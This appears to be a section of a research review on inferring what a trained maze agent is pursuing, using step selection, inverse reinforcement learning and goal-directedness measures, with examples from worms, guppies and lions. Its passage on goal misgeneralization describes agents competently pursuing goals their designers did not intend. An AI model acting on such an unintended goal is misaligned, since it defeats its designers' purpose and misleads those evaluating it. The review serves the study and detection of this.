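In a whole maze, the exit is usually many moves away, so distance to the exit is the natural feature. Todorov gives some support for this choice. If every step costs the agent ρ until it reaches its goal, then as ρ grows, the total cost from any state divided by ρ approaches the number of steps on the shortest path. Todorov tested this on a map of 190,914 internet routers with ρ set to 40, and rounding down each estimated path length gave the true length. So when the cost per step is high, value falls by nearly the same amount with each extra step from the goal, as a single distance coefficient assumes.

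When each step carries a smaller penalty, value also depends on how many good routes there are. In a small example of Todorov's, an agent at one junction could take any branch and still reach the goal by a shortest path, so it kept to its default and incurred no penalty for steering. At another junction it had to steer towards one particular branch, which incurred a penalty of 0.6. If lamps tend to stand where several routes lead to the exit, an agent that ignores lamps could therefore still have a positive lamp coefficient after the designer has allowed for distance. Giving each range of distances its own coefficient wouldn't help, because the two kinds of junction could be equally far from the exit.

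The effect of distance or direction to the goal may also be hard to separate from the habit of going straight on. An animal that has been heading for a target is already facing it, so carrying straight on and moving towards the target are nearly the same thing. Duchesne and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by combining two animals that started in opposite corners of the map. They also stopped each track before the animal spent long wandering around its target. Bouderbala, Nicosia and Fortin (2026), in *Behavioural state inference from movement and environmental data*, report that a very strong pull is almost impossible to separate from the habit of going straight on, and that a weak one is hard to detect. This is a reason to start runs in the lamp maze from many different places.

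Duchesne and colleagues adjusted for the next meadow when they analysed bison trails. Gaps in the canopy, which might be only waypoints, still had a positive coefficient. This suggests that the trails bent towards gaps more than the meadow's direction could explain. But gaps might offer food or just be easier to walk through, and either would raise the coefficient.

### Goals that nobody has thought of

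The designer can adjust only for goals that are in the model. Including the exit accounts for an agent that seeks exits, but a trained network may have learned to seek something else that tends to be near lamps, such as a wide room or a certain colour of floor. The lamp's coefficient would then include the agent's attraction to the room or the floor.

Ecologists have the same trouble when they study memory. An animal may return to a place because it remembers it or because the place has something it likes. Kim, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying signals of memory from observations of animal movements*, warn that an analysis can attribute the effect of an unmeasured feature to memory, or the effect of memory to a feature. Dejeante and colleagues showed in simulations that leaving out familiarity exaggerates the effect of habitat. They also cite earlier work in which leaving out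 a physical feature produced an apparent preference for familiar places.

Kim and colleagues contrast this reliance on statistical controls with experiments on birds that store food. A bird that returns to its store might remember the food or might just like that kind of spot. In one experiment, researchers made Clark's nutcrackers store food in places the birds didn't prefer, and the birds still went back to them. This design let the researchers test for memory without listing everything a nutcracker might like about a place.

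Similarly, placing the lamp at random in the agent's maze removes, on average, any correlation between the lamp's position and the maze's other features, including those the designer hasn't thought to measure.

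## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover that step selection cannot?

A step-selection coefficient combines the reward at the lamp with the reward the agent can expect afterwards, and placing lamps at random doesn't separate the two. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant to separate them by finding one reward function that would explain all of an agent's moves together. What the agent does after reaching the lamp is then evidence about why it went there.

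### From best policies to likely paths

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assume that the agent behaves optimally and characterize every reward function that would make its policy optimal. Under any such function, the action the agent takes in each state must lead to at least as much value as any other action.

Usually, far too many reward functions would make the observed behavior optimal. Suppose an agent at the fork between the lamp cell and the blank cell always goes to the lamp and then to the exit. A reward for exits would explain this, but so would a reward for lamps or any mixture of the two. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every policy is then optimal.

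Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a unique answer more often, but that answer may be wrong. If rewards can range from 0 to 1, assigning a reward of 1 to both the exit and the lamp gives the widest total margin at the fork, even if the agent went there only for the exit.

Real agents also make mistakes, and an agent that sometimes takes the worse branch isn't optimal under any informative reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give every path a probability. In an environment where moves never fail,

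chance of a path = exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …) ÷ Z

where each f counts how often the path meets some feature, such as a lamp, each θ is the reward for meeting it once, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the agent's average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it is as spread out as those averages allow and adds no preference that they don't require.

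To fit the weights, the program starts from a guess and repeatedly changes each θ in proportion to

observed average feature count − average count predicted from the current weights

If the agent meets more lamps than the model predicts, the program raises the lamp's weight. The prediction requires planning. The program works backwards from the ends of the paths to find the chance of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the agent would visit each state.

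Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting policy, which is called soft-optimal, as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = ln(sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions)

chance of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

An ordinary planner would set V to the largest Q and always take the action with that Q. The soft version gives every action some chance of being taken, with worse actions less likely, so it treats an agent's errors as random mistakes. If every state offers the same number of moves, the soft version is Todorov's model with all moves equally likely by default.

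Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model learned how strongly the drivers preferred or avoided different types of road and turn. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the route it rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected time. The model was given each trip's destination, so the test was of how drivers like to travel, not what they were travelling towards.

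### The same fork with two answers

Agent A gets a reward of 2 for exits and agent B gets a reward of 1.43 for lamps, yet both take the lamp's branch 81% of the time. Per run, A averages 0.81 lamps and 0.71 exits, while B averages 0.81 lamps and 0.40 exits. A model with both reward weights at zero takes each branch half the time, which is the agents' default, and predicts 0.50 lamps and 0.25 exits.

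The fit therefore begins by raising both weights for both agents. With each change equal to the gap in counts, A's lamp weight climbs to 0.62 in five rounds, then sinks back towards zero as the exit's weight approaches 2. A designer who stopped the fit too early would conclude that lamps reward A. The table compares the final weights with the coefficients of an SSF fitted to all the moves:

| Agent | SSF, lamp | SSF, exit | IRL, lamp | IRL, exit |
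|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 | 0 |

The exit's coefficient already differs between the agents in the SSF, but the model doesn't connect that coefficient with the choice at the fork. IRL subtracts the value of what lies beyond the lamp from the value of going to the lamp, which leaves nothing for A and the full 1.43 for B.

This matters if the designer wants to predict behaviour in a new maze. When the exit is moved behind the blank cell, A's IRL weights correctly predict that A will take the lamp's branch 19% of the time if it can see the exit. The SSF's lamp coefficient still predicts 81%. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) says the main reason to recover the reward is that a rule that merely imitates an agent may fail once the environment changes.

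The extra information is less precise. After 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.25 for A's lamp coefficient in the SSF and about 0.39 for its lamp reward, because the reward estimate also depends on how well the designer has measured the exit's reward.

The calculation above used the agents' own default movement, but the original maximum entropy formula has no movement kernel and gives equal probability to paths with equal reward. Two of the three paths at the fork pass the lamp, so the formula predicts that an agent with no rewards will pass it 67% of the time, but an agent that picks a branch at random passes it 50% of the time. The fitted lamp reward for that agent is then ln(1/2), or −0.69, which wrongly suggests that it dislikes lamps.

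Ziebart and colleagues see an advantage in giving equally good paths equal probabilities. If a model chooses step by step, a route that branches off early can get 50% of the traffic while two equally good routes that split later get 25% each. Their argument suits taxi drivers, who presumably plan whole routes, but the fitted kernel is a better default for an agent that habitually chooses one junction at a time.

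### What the designer has to supply

Beyond what an SSF needs, IRL requires the dynamics of the environment, a discount rate and a model of how well the agent plans.

The dynamics specify where every action leads, including actions the agent seldom takes, and how often a move fails to lead where it was meant to. If outcomes depend heavily on chance, the simple path formula can mislead. Gleave and Toyer show that it can make a risky shortcut look likely merely because the shortcut would bring a high reward if it succeeded, as though the agent could control whether it did. The soft-optimal policy avoids this by averaging over the possible outcomes of each action.

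Whether the lamp appears rewarding can depend on the assumed discount rate, γ. At the fork, A's choices imply that going to the lamp is worth 1.43 and that the moves available from there are also worth 1.43, so the estimated lamp reward is 1.43 − γ × 1.43. This is zero if the designer assumes that γ is 1, 0.72 if γ is 0.5, and 1.43, the same as the SSF coefficient, if γ is 0. All three estimates fit A's moves at the fork perfectly.

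Zheng (2023) notes in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have paid little attention to the choice of discount factor, γ. Schafer and colleagues, working on guppies, set γ to 1 because their recordings were short, and suggest a lower value for longer ones. For a trained agent, the designer usually knows the γ used in training, but the network may have learned a shorter horizon than that value implies.

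Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum entropy methods implicitly assume that the agent is short-sighted, which would make them little different from step selection. But Gleave and Toyer derive the same path formula by assuming a far-sighted agent, if runs have a limited length and moves never fail. So the criticism should not apply to a simple maze.

An error about what the agent knows can do much more damage than an error about how noisy its choices are. If A's choices were twice as noisy as the designer assumed, the estimated rewards would all be half their true size, but the lamp's reward would still be zero.

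### Worms, guppies and a lion

The closest animal parallel to the lamp comes from an experiment on worms. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, raised the roundworm *C. elegans* at 20°C with plenty of food, then placed 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour. The worms gathered near 20°C even though there was no food on the plate. That temperature had accompanied food while they were being raised, much as the lamp accompanied the exit.

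A worm can't know its position on the plate, so the team described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. By default, a worm would keep going with some random variation. Using Todorov's model, the team first fitted the value of each state, penalizing abrupt differences between similar states, and then calculated the rewards from those values.

Fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change. They favoured warming when they were too cold and cooling when they were too warm, and tended to move along lines of equal temperature. To check that these patterns weren't due to chance, the team repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffled temperature records that preserved the original autocorrelation. Both patterns were stronger in the real data (p < 0.001 for each). The method missed sharp turns, which were rare in the data.

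Worms raised at 20°C without food avoided that temperature. Comparing them with the fed worms is like comparing agents trained with and without a link between lamp and exit, and it gives better evidence than the fitted rewards that the pairing with food made 20°C attractive. The rewards can't show whether fed worms seek 20°C for its own sake or as a sign of food, because food was not part of the state and the model had to assign all the reward to temperature and its changes. The team also based most of its interpretation on the values rather than the rewards, so the main findings come from the part of the model that step selection shares.

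Schafer and colleagues likewise report values for their guppies, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each of 1,296 combinations of a fish's angles to the group and to the shelter. A fish's route can look like a preference in these results. The fish seemed to favour headings that left the shelter 35 to 55 degrees to their right, but many had first swum across the tank to the left and later had to turn right to reach it. The team didn't estimate default movement from the fish.

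Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017), in *Learning from lions*, looked for places that attract an animal without listing candidates in advance. They used 200 GPS positions from one lion in Zimbabwe, recorded over less than 12 days. Their model treats the lion's acceleration as a force that pulls it towards places of higher utility, and maps where the forces converge. Two of the strongest points of attraction lay near waterholes, although the model had no data on waterhole locations.

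This method is only related to IRL, because its model doesn't compute a policy or plan ahead. It would suit a designer who did not yet suspect the lamp. But the two waterholes it identified were also the ones the lion visited most, so a simple map of the lion's positions might have revealed them too. The model also has no separate term for habits or obstacles. In a maze, it would count a turn forced by a wall as attraction to something around the corner.

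Later methods allow rewards to change over time. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, found that mice hunting crickets switched among a few objectives during each trial, and that other mice's rewards shifted as they learned a labyrinth. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* describes work by Ashwood and colleagues, who found that rewards varied over time and differed between mice with and without restricted water. A trained agent might similarly seek lamps early in a run and exits later, and a single reward function would not separate these preferences.

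### Time spent against planning

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of inferring a preference, with people as the observers. In one experiment, 150 participants watched a "blob monster" move around a grid of hexagons, seeking either trees, red ground or the participant's own robot. After each game, they rated how much the monster liked each of the three. Almost all participants gave ratings that were more accurate than chance.

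The team then asked which algorithm best reproduced the ratings. The simplest measured how long the monster spent on each feature. Another counted the features ahead of it in its direction of travel, and a third compared those features with the ones in the other five directions, which is roughly step selection without a movement kernel. The planning-based model proposed a set of rewards, calculated how likely each of the monster's moves would be under them, and updated its estimate by Bayes' rule.

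The planning-based model had an adjusted R² of 0.09, so it explained only about 9% of the variation in ratings between people after correcting for its complexity. The other models scored −0.34 or lower, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time.

Maximum entropy IRL also plans, but it was among the models that did badly. Wise and colleagues suggest that this was because most cells contained no features, so feature counts provided little information. Their version also couldn't handle moving targets, so it couldn't account for the robot.

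The study measured agreement with people's ratings, and the monster was a program that planned its route to maximize reward. Both facts favour inference based on planning. This kind of inference might have less of an advantage when applied to a network that has learned a collection of habits.

### A bonus that changes nothing

Even unlimited data from one environment leaves the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and any values one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both:

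r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

where π(a|s) is the chance of action a in state s, and λ sets how random the agent's choices are. A maze with 101 cells and four actions in each has 404 rewards to find. The four chances in each cell add up to one, so the policy supplies only 303 independent numbers. That leaves 101 free choices, one value for each cell.

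Reward shaping is a simple example. Suppose agent A also gets a bonus of 5 for entering the lamp's cell and loses 5 on leaving it. Every path through the cell gains and loses the same amount, so A behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping A's behavior unchanged would require a bonus of 4.95 on entry, a penalty of 0.05 for each step A stays, and a penalty of 5 on leaving.

Behaviour alone can't show whether lamps give A a reward that it later loses in full or no reward at all. This ambiguity doesn't affect attraction, because removing the lamp would change the number of visits by the same amount in either case.

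IRL gets a definite answer by restricting the possible rewards. The reward of zero for A's lamp depended on the assumption that only lamps and exits could have nonzero rewards. If the rewards are instead 5 for the lamp, −3 for the exit and −5 for the dead end behind the lamp, the path to the exit still totals 2 and the other paths still total 0. These rewards therefore explain A's behaviour equally well.

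Gleave and Toyer distinguish ambiguities in the reward that never affect the best policy, such as shaping, from those that would affect it in states nobody has observed. The designer can ignore the first kind. The strange rewards for dead ends are the second kind, and a different maze would expose them.

### Testing the reward in other mazes

With the exit behind the blank cell, A would take the lamp's branch 66% of the time under the strange rewards, but 19% under its true rewards. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount rates, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

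In the proof, rewards depend on states and actions and stay the same across environments. If a reward can also depend on the move from one cell to the next, a bonus for entering a cell and a penalty for leaving it will cancel in every maze, so adding mazes would not reveal them. The environments must also differ enough to keep small errors in the estimated policies from becoming large errors in the recovered reward.

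Varying the discount rate is harder with trained agents, because it would usually mean training another network, which might learn a different goal. Researchers can change the maze and keep the same network. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh (2016), in which the observer chooses the environments. With suitable environments, the observer can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant.

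Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that this result requires an agent that sees the whole state, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A maze designer can build new mazes and let the agent see all of each one, but can't assume that the agent generalizes well, because that is what the designer is trying to find out.

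### When the agent is mistaken

The version of A that can't see the exit from the fork and relies on lamps still takes the lamp's branch 81% of the time when the exit is behind the blank cell. When it takes the other branch, it sees the exit and goes to it 88% of the time. IRL with the true map then estimates a reward of 2 for the exit and 2.87 for the lamp, although A gets no reward from lamps.

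The designer would be right that A is drawn to lamps but wrong about why. The IRL model was built on the assumption that A knew where its moves would lead, so it fitted a reward to behaviour that came from a false expectation. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that this sort of mismatch between expectation and reality limits any inference from behaviour. As Arghal and colleagues summarize the result, differences between an agent's internal model and the real environment, and shifts to unfamiliar situations, strictly limit what an observer can learn about the agent's goals.

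Arghal and colleagues also cite Skalse and Abate (2023) on two weaknesses of IRL: the assumed model of behaviour may be wrong, and the data may leave the reward undetermined. More data would not help with either. In the example, further runs would only make the designer more certain that lamps are worth 2.87.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue more generally that behaviour depends on both a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions, and that an observer sees only the behaviour they produce together. Agent B might like lamps and be good at seeking them. It might equally dislike lamps and be systematically bad at avoiding them, with a reward of −1.43 and a planner that favours the lowest value. Or it might have no rewards and follow fixed rules.

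Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the predictions the same in every maze, so observing the agent in more environments can't distinguish the reversed pair from the original. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish them either, because such perverse combinations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

The designer of a trained agent has more evidence than an observer of people or animals. The designer knows that training rewarded exits and can check that the agent reaches them, so it is very implausible that the agent tries to minimize its reward. But this evidence comes from outside the log, and it is much less useful for distinguishing an agent that wants exits but has false expectations from one that wants lamps.

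### What the extra assumptions buy

| | Step selection | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each move and the other moves open at the time | The same, with enough moves after the agent reaches the lamp, preferably in several environments |
| Assumptions | A suitable movement kernel and the right features | Default movement, the right features, the dynamics, the discount rate and how the agent plans |
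| Computation | One regression | Usually a new planning problem at each round of fitting |
| Typical error | Attributes later rewards to the lamp | Explains false expectations or short-sightedness as a reward for the lamp |

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the disproportionate growth of computation with problem size among the field's main challenges. This growth hardly matters in a maze of 101 cells, and fitting the values first, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, avoids the repeated planning. The growth matters much more when the state includes the positions of many objects or everything in a camera image.

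IRL adds sources of error and little information if a designer only wants to know whether the lamp influences the agent's moves. It becomes useful when the designer wants to know whether the lamp or the exit explains that influence, and has a log of the agent choosing between them when it could see both.

IRL will also return a reward function for an agent that has no goal. With a poor model of default movement, it might attribute a habit of following the right-hand wall to a liking for whatever stands beside that wall. One family of goal-directedness measures builds on maximum entropy IRL to quantify how well any such reward predicts the agent's behaviour.

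## How do behavioural measures of goal-directedness rule out chance?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent has a goal. Measures of goal-directedness test this assumption by comparing the agent with a mover that lacks the goal, such as one that reacts in fixed ways or picks actions at random. The choice of comparison matters because an agent may seem goal-directed next to a random mover but not next to one with the same movement habits.

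### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its mechanism, as we do for a falling stone, or we can treat it as a rational being with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

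Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this choice into a calculation. They call a system an agent if a goal explains its moves better, and a device if fixed reactions do. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | track) = P(track | agent) ÷ (P(track | agent) + P(track | device))

Their devices live in a small grid world and react only to their last move and the type of cell in front of them. With four moves and six types of cell, there are 24 possible contexts. In each context, the model gives an action the probability

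(times the device has taken that action there + 1) ÷ (times it has been there + 4)

So it starts with a quarter for each action and learns any habit from the track itself.

Their agents each have the goal of reaching one of four coloured balloons. An agent makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over the four balloons and over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

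The team then steered a triangle around the grid in various ways. The table gives the negative logarithm of each track's probability, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

| Track | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Near 0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Near 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
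| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Near 100% |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The second row is encouraging for the lamp maze, because a wall-follower counts as a device even though it moves in an orderly way. The fourth row shows that a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. Random moves fit neither the device explanation nor the agent explanation well.

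In another track, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Treating the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal explained the track worse than treating it as a device (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but treating it as an agent that could switch goals explained the track far better than either (30.3). A network that seeks lamps early in a run and seeks exits later could likewise be mistaken for a device if the test's designer allowed for only one goal.

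The comparison can also favour the agent model over the device model when habit is the right explanation. Suppose a walker that always goes straight on covers ten cells of a corridor, with the lamp somewhere ahead and three other candidate objects behind. Averaging (1 − ε)¹⁰ over all values of ε gives 1/11, and the lamp is one of four possible goals, so an agent would produce this track with probability of about 1/44. For a device, the probability is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which comes to 1/286. The comparison therefore gives an 87% probability that the walker is an agent, rising to 95% after 20 cells.

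The device explanation does badly here because it has to learn the habit from scratch, while the designer supplied the lamp as a candidate goal in advance. More runs with the lamp elsewhere would correct the error, since only the habit would still predict the walker's moves. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and his co-authors tested their method only in small grid worlds.

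### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of goal misgeneralization. Write τ for a trajectory, p_agt(τ) for its probability averaged over a set of possible reward functions, and p_dev(τ) for its probability averaged over a set of devices. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if, in an environment unlike training,

1. the policy earns little of the reward its designer intended, and
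2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the policy's trajectories.

The second condition excludes agents that have broken down. Bayes' rule then shows which goal the policy seems to pursue. The probability of a reward function R, given the trajectory τ, is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) times the prior probability of R.

The researchers tested the definition on tracks they generated in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and they allowed any accessible square to be the goal. One kind of track always took the shortest path to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. Its negative log-likelihood was 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device, which made an agent nearly certain. Another kind imitated a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. Its negative log-likelihood was 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, which made the probability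 of an agent 7%.

These tracks came from scripts, not trained networks, and the two kinds were very different. The check didn't include a competent habit, such as following a wall to the exit, which would be harder to tell from a goal. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a sensible prior over goals is difficult and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

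### Prediction compared with random moves

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the device with a mover that picks every action with equal probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the gain in predicting an agent's actions from a goal instead of from uniformly random choice. It uses the soft-optimal policies of maximum entropy IRL, which take better actions more often. For a utility function U, which expresses the goal as a number,

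MEG = the maximum over β of the average total of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/k)]

where a is the action the agent took, k is the number of actions open to it, and π_β(a) is the probability that a soft-optimal policy for U would take that action. The total runs over all the decisions in a run, and the average over many runs. The number β sets how consistently the policy pursues U. For a single move with a utility of 1 for the lamp's branch and 0 for the others, it is just the selection coefficient measured against equally likely moves.

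"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each side a probability of 0.5 would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

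Multiplying the utility by ten doesn't change the score, since a smaller β compensates. A goal that the agent can't affect always scores zero. But because β can be negative, a mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes toward it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than random, which a designer would want if some agents avoid lamps.

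When nobody knows which goal to test, as is often the case, the program can search a whole class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent, for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues compared the two versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent must reach a corner without stepping onto a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge.

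The first experiment increased how often the agent deviated from its best policy. With a deviation rate ε of 0.1, the agent scored 2.4 nats against the environment's own reward and 26.1 against the best utility function the search found. At ε = 0.9, both scores were below 0.1 nats. The large gap at ε = 0.1 may arise because a soft-optimal policy rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this agent was as likely to deviate next to the cliff as anywhere else.

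In the second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy while the goal grew from one square to four. Its score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. A larger goal lets more policies succeed, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The best score from the search stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent whose goal was only those squares.

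### Testing the uniform baseline

A random mover is easy to beat. The agent from the junction example goes ahead 50% of the time, left 20%, right 20% and back 10%, whether or not there is a lamp. Suppose the lamp is straight ahead. The soft-optimal policy that fits best gives the lamp's branch a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 1/6, so the MEG for "seeks the lamp" is

0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.25) + 0.5 ln((1/6) ÷ 0.25) = 0.14 nats

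An agent that ignores lamps still gets three-quarters of the mouse's score. The designer can correct for this by replacing the uniform choice with the agent's own movement kernel, both as the baseline and as the default in the soft-optimal policy. The agent's movement habits then predict the 50%, so adding the lamp doesn't improve the prediction and the gain is zero.

| Junction | Gain over uniform moves | Gain over the movement kernel |
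|---|---|---|
| Lamp ahead, agent ignores it and goes ahead 50% of the time | 0.14 | 0 |
| Lamp on the left, agent is drawn to it and turns left 40% of the time | 0.05 | 0.10 |

So the uniform baseline ranks the two agents in the wrong order. The kernel version is the average gain in log-likelihood when a step-selection function adds the lamp to a model of pure habit, and this gain can be tested for significance. With 100 independent choices and a known kernel, sampling error would give an agent that ignores lamps a gain above 0.019 nats only about 5% of the time.

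Varying the lamp's position can make the uniform baseline usable. MacDermott and colleagues show that the predictive gain has a single peak as β varies, and that its slope at β = 0 is the agent's average utility minus that of a random mover. If those two utilities are equal, the peak is at β = 0 and the score is zero. When the lamp is equally likely to be on any of the four branches, the agent that ignores it takes the lamp's branch 25% of the time on average, the same as a random mover, so it scores zero. An agent with the same habits that is also drawn to lamps, with a selection coefficient of 0.98, takes the lamp's branch 44% of the time and scores 0.08.

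The designer has to fit one β to all the junctions together. Fitting a separate β for each lamp position would give the indifferent agent 0.14 nats with the lamp ahead, 0.01 with it on either side and 0.07 with it behind. None of these values is negative, so they can't cancel, and their average is 0.06.

For whole runs, whether an agent that ignores lamps scores zero depends on how the designer defines the utility. If the utility is the time spent on the lamp's cell, such an agent will match the random mover and score zero, provided that all runs have the same length and the lamp's cell is chosen uniformly at random. If the utility is whether the agent reaches the lamp at least once, random placement doesn't guarantee a score of zero. In the earlier invented counts, random actions led to the lamp's spot in 22 mazes out of 100, and the trained agent reached it in 58 even with the lamp removed.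 The trained agent would score well above zero just because it explores better.

Waypoints remain a problem even with a better baseline. At the fork, agent A pursues exits and agent B pursues lamps, but both take the lamp's branch 81% of the time. Each scores about 0.2 nats both for "reach the lamp cell" and for "reach the exit". MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the target, provided the measure considers every utility function over each of them. They call such states pseudo-terminal goals. An agent that heads for an exit through the lamp's cell will therefore seem at least as drawn to the cell as to the exit.

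The score also depends on which variables the designer tests. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so the target has to be something in the world, such as the agent's position. Low scores on the tested variables don't show that the agent has no goal, because it may be drawn to something the designer left out, such as lamps.

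### A habit that fails to adapt

Researchers in animal learning also test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting from a habit that continues after it stops being rewarded. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a 2026 paper, describes their standard test, reward devaluation. A rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old spot after very little further training, this counts as evidence that it was pursuing water. If it keeps going there, it is acting from habit.

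*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. MacDermott and colleagues object that the resulting procedure gives only a yes or no, and that the answer can change with how the analyst draws the causal model of the same system. But they also suggest that changing the effects of a system's actions might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only while they correlate with the true goal.

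Moving the exit behind the blank cell at the fork was a test of this sort. If the agent could see the exit and still went to the lamp, it might be acting from habit, or the lamp might be its goal. Moving the lamp as well would help tell these apart, because a habit of turning left would take the agent to where the lamp used to be.

### Performance compared with ability

A low score can mean that an agent lacks skill and not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

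(agent's average performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than it would by acting at random. A weak agent can therefore score 1 on a task it often fails.

The difficult part is finding out what an agent can do. In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest tower, but each measurement of a block's height has a typical error of 10%. The model can improve its estimates by measuring repeatedly. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The formula uses the simulated builder's average tower height as the best performance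 and the height of a tower of two randomly chosen blocks as the random performance.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1, especially on tasks that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when finding its height was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. The models' ranking was fairly similar across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Urging a model to try hard helped only a little.

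The random baseline causes the same trouble here as in MEG. Suppose the maze agent can reach a visible object at the lamp's spot in 90 mazes out of 100 when reaching it is rewarded. Its 60 visits to the lamp, against 22 for random actions, give a score of (60 − 22) ÷ (90 − 22), or 0.56. But it made 58 visits with the lamp removed, and using that as the baseline gives (60 − 58) ÷ (90 − 58), or 0.06. The agent whose visits fell from 60 to 15 when the lamp was removed would score 0.60. The denominator still helps show whether 45 extra visits are nearly all the agent could manage or only a small part of that.

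*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a different scale, which runs from the lowest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve to the highest. An agent scores zero only if it avoids the lamp as well as any policy could, so an indifferent agent can score well above zero. The thesis notes that a random agent might appear intentional by chance.

Everitt and colleagues measured only goals stated in the prompt. They also used the number of repeated measurements as a separate sign of persistence, but found that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so that number doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort. Similarly, the time an agent spends beside a lamp doesn't show whether it stays there out of habit or deliberately.

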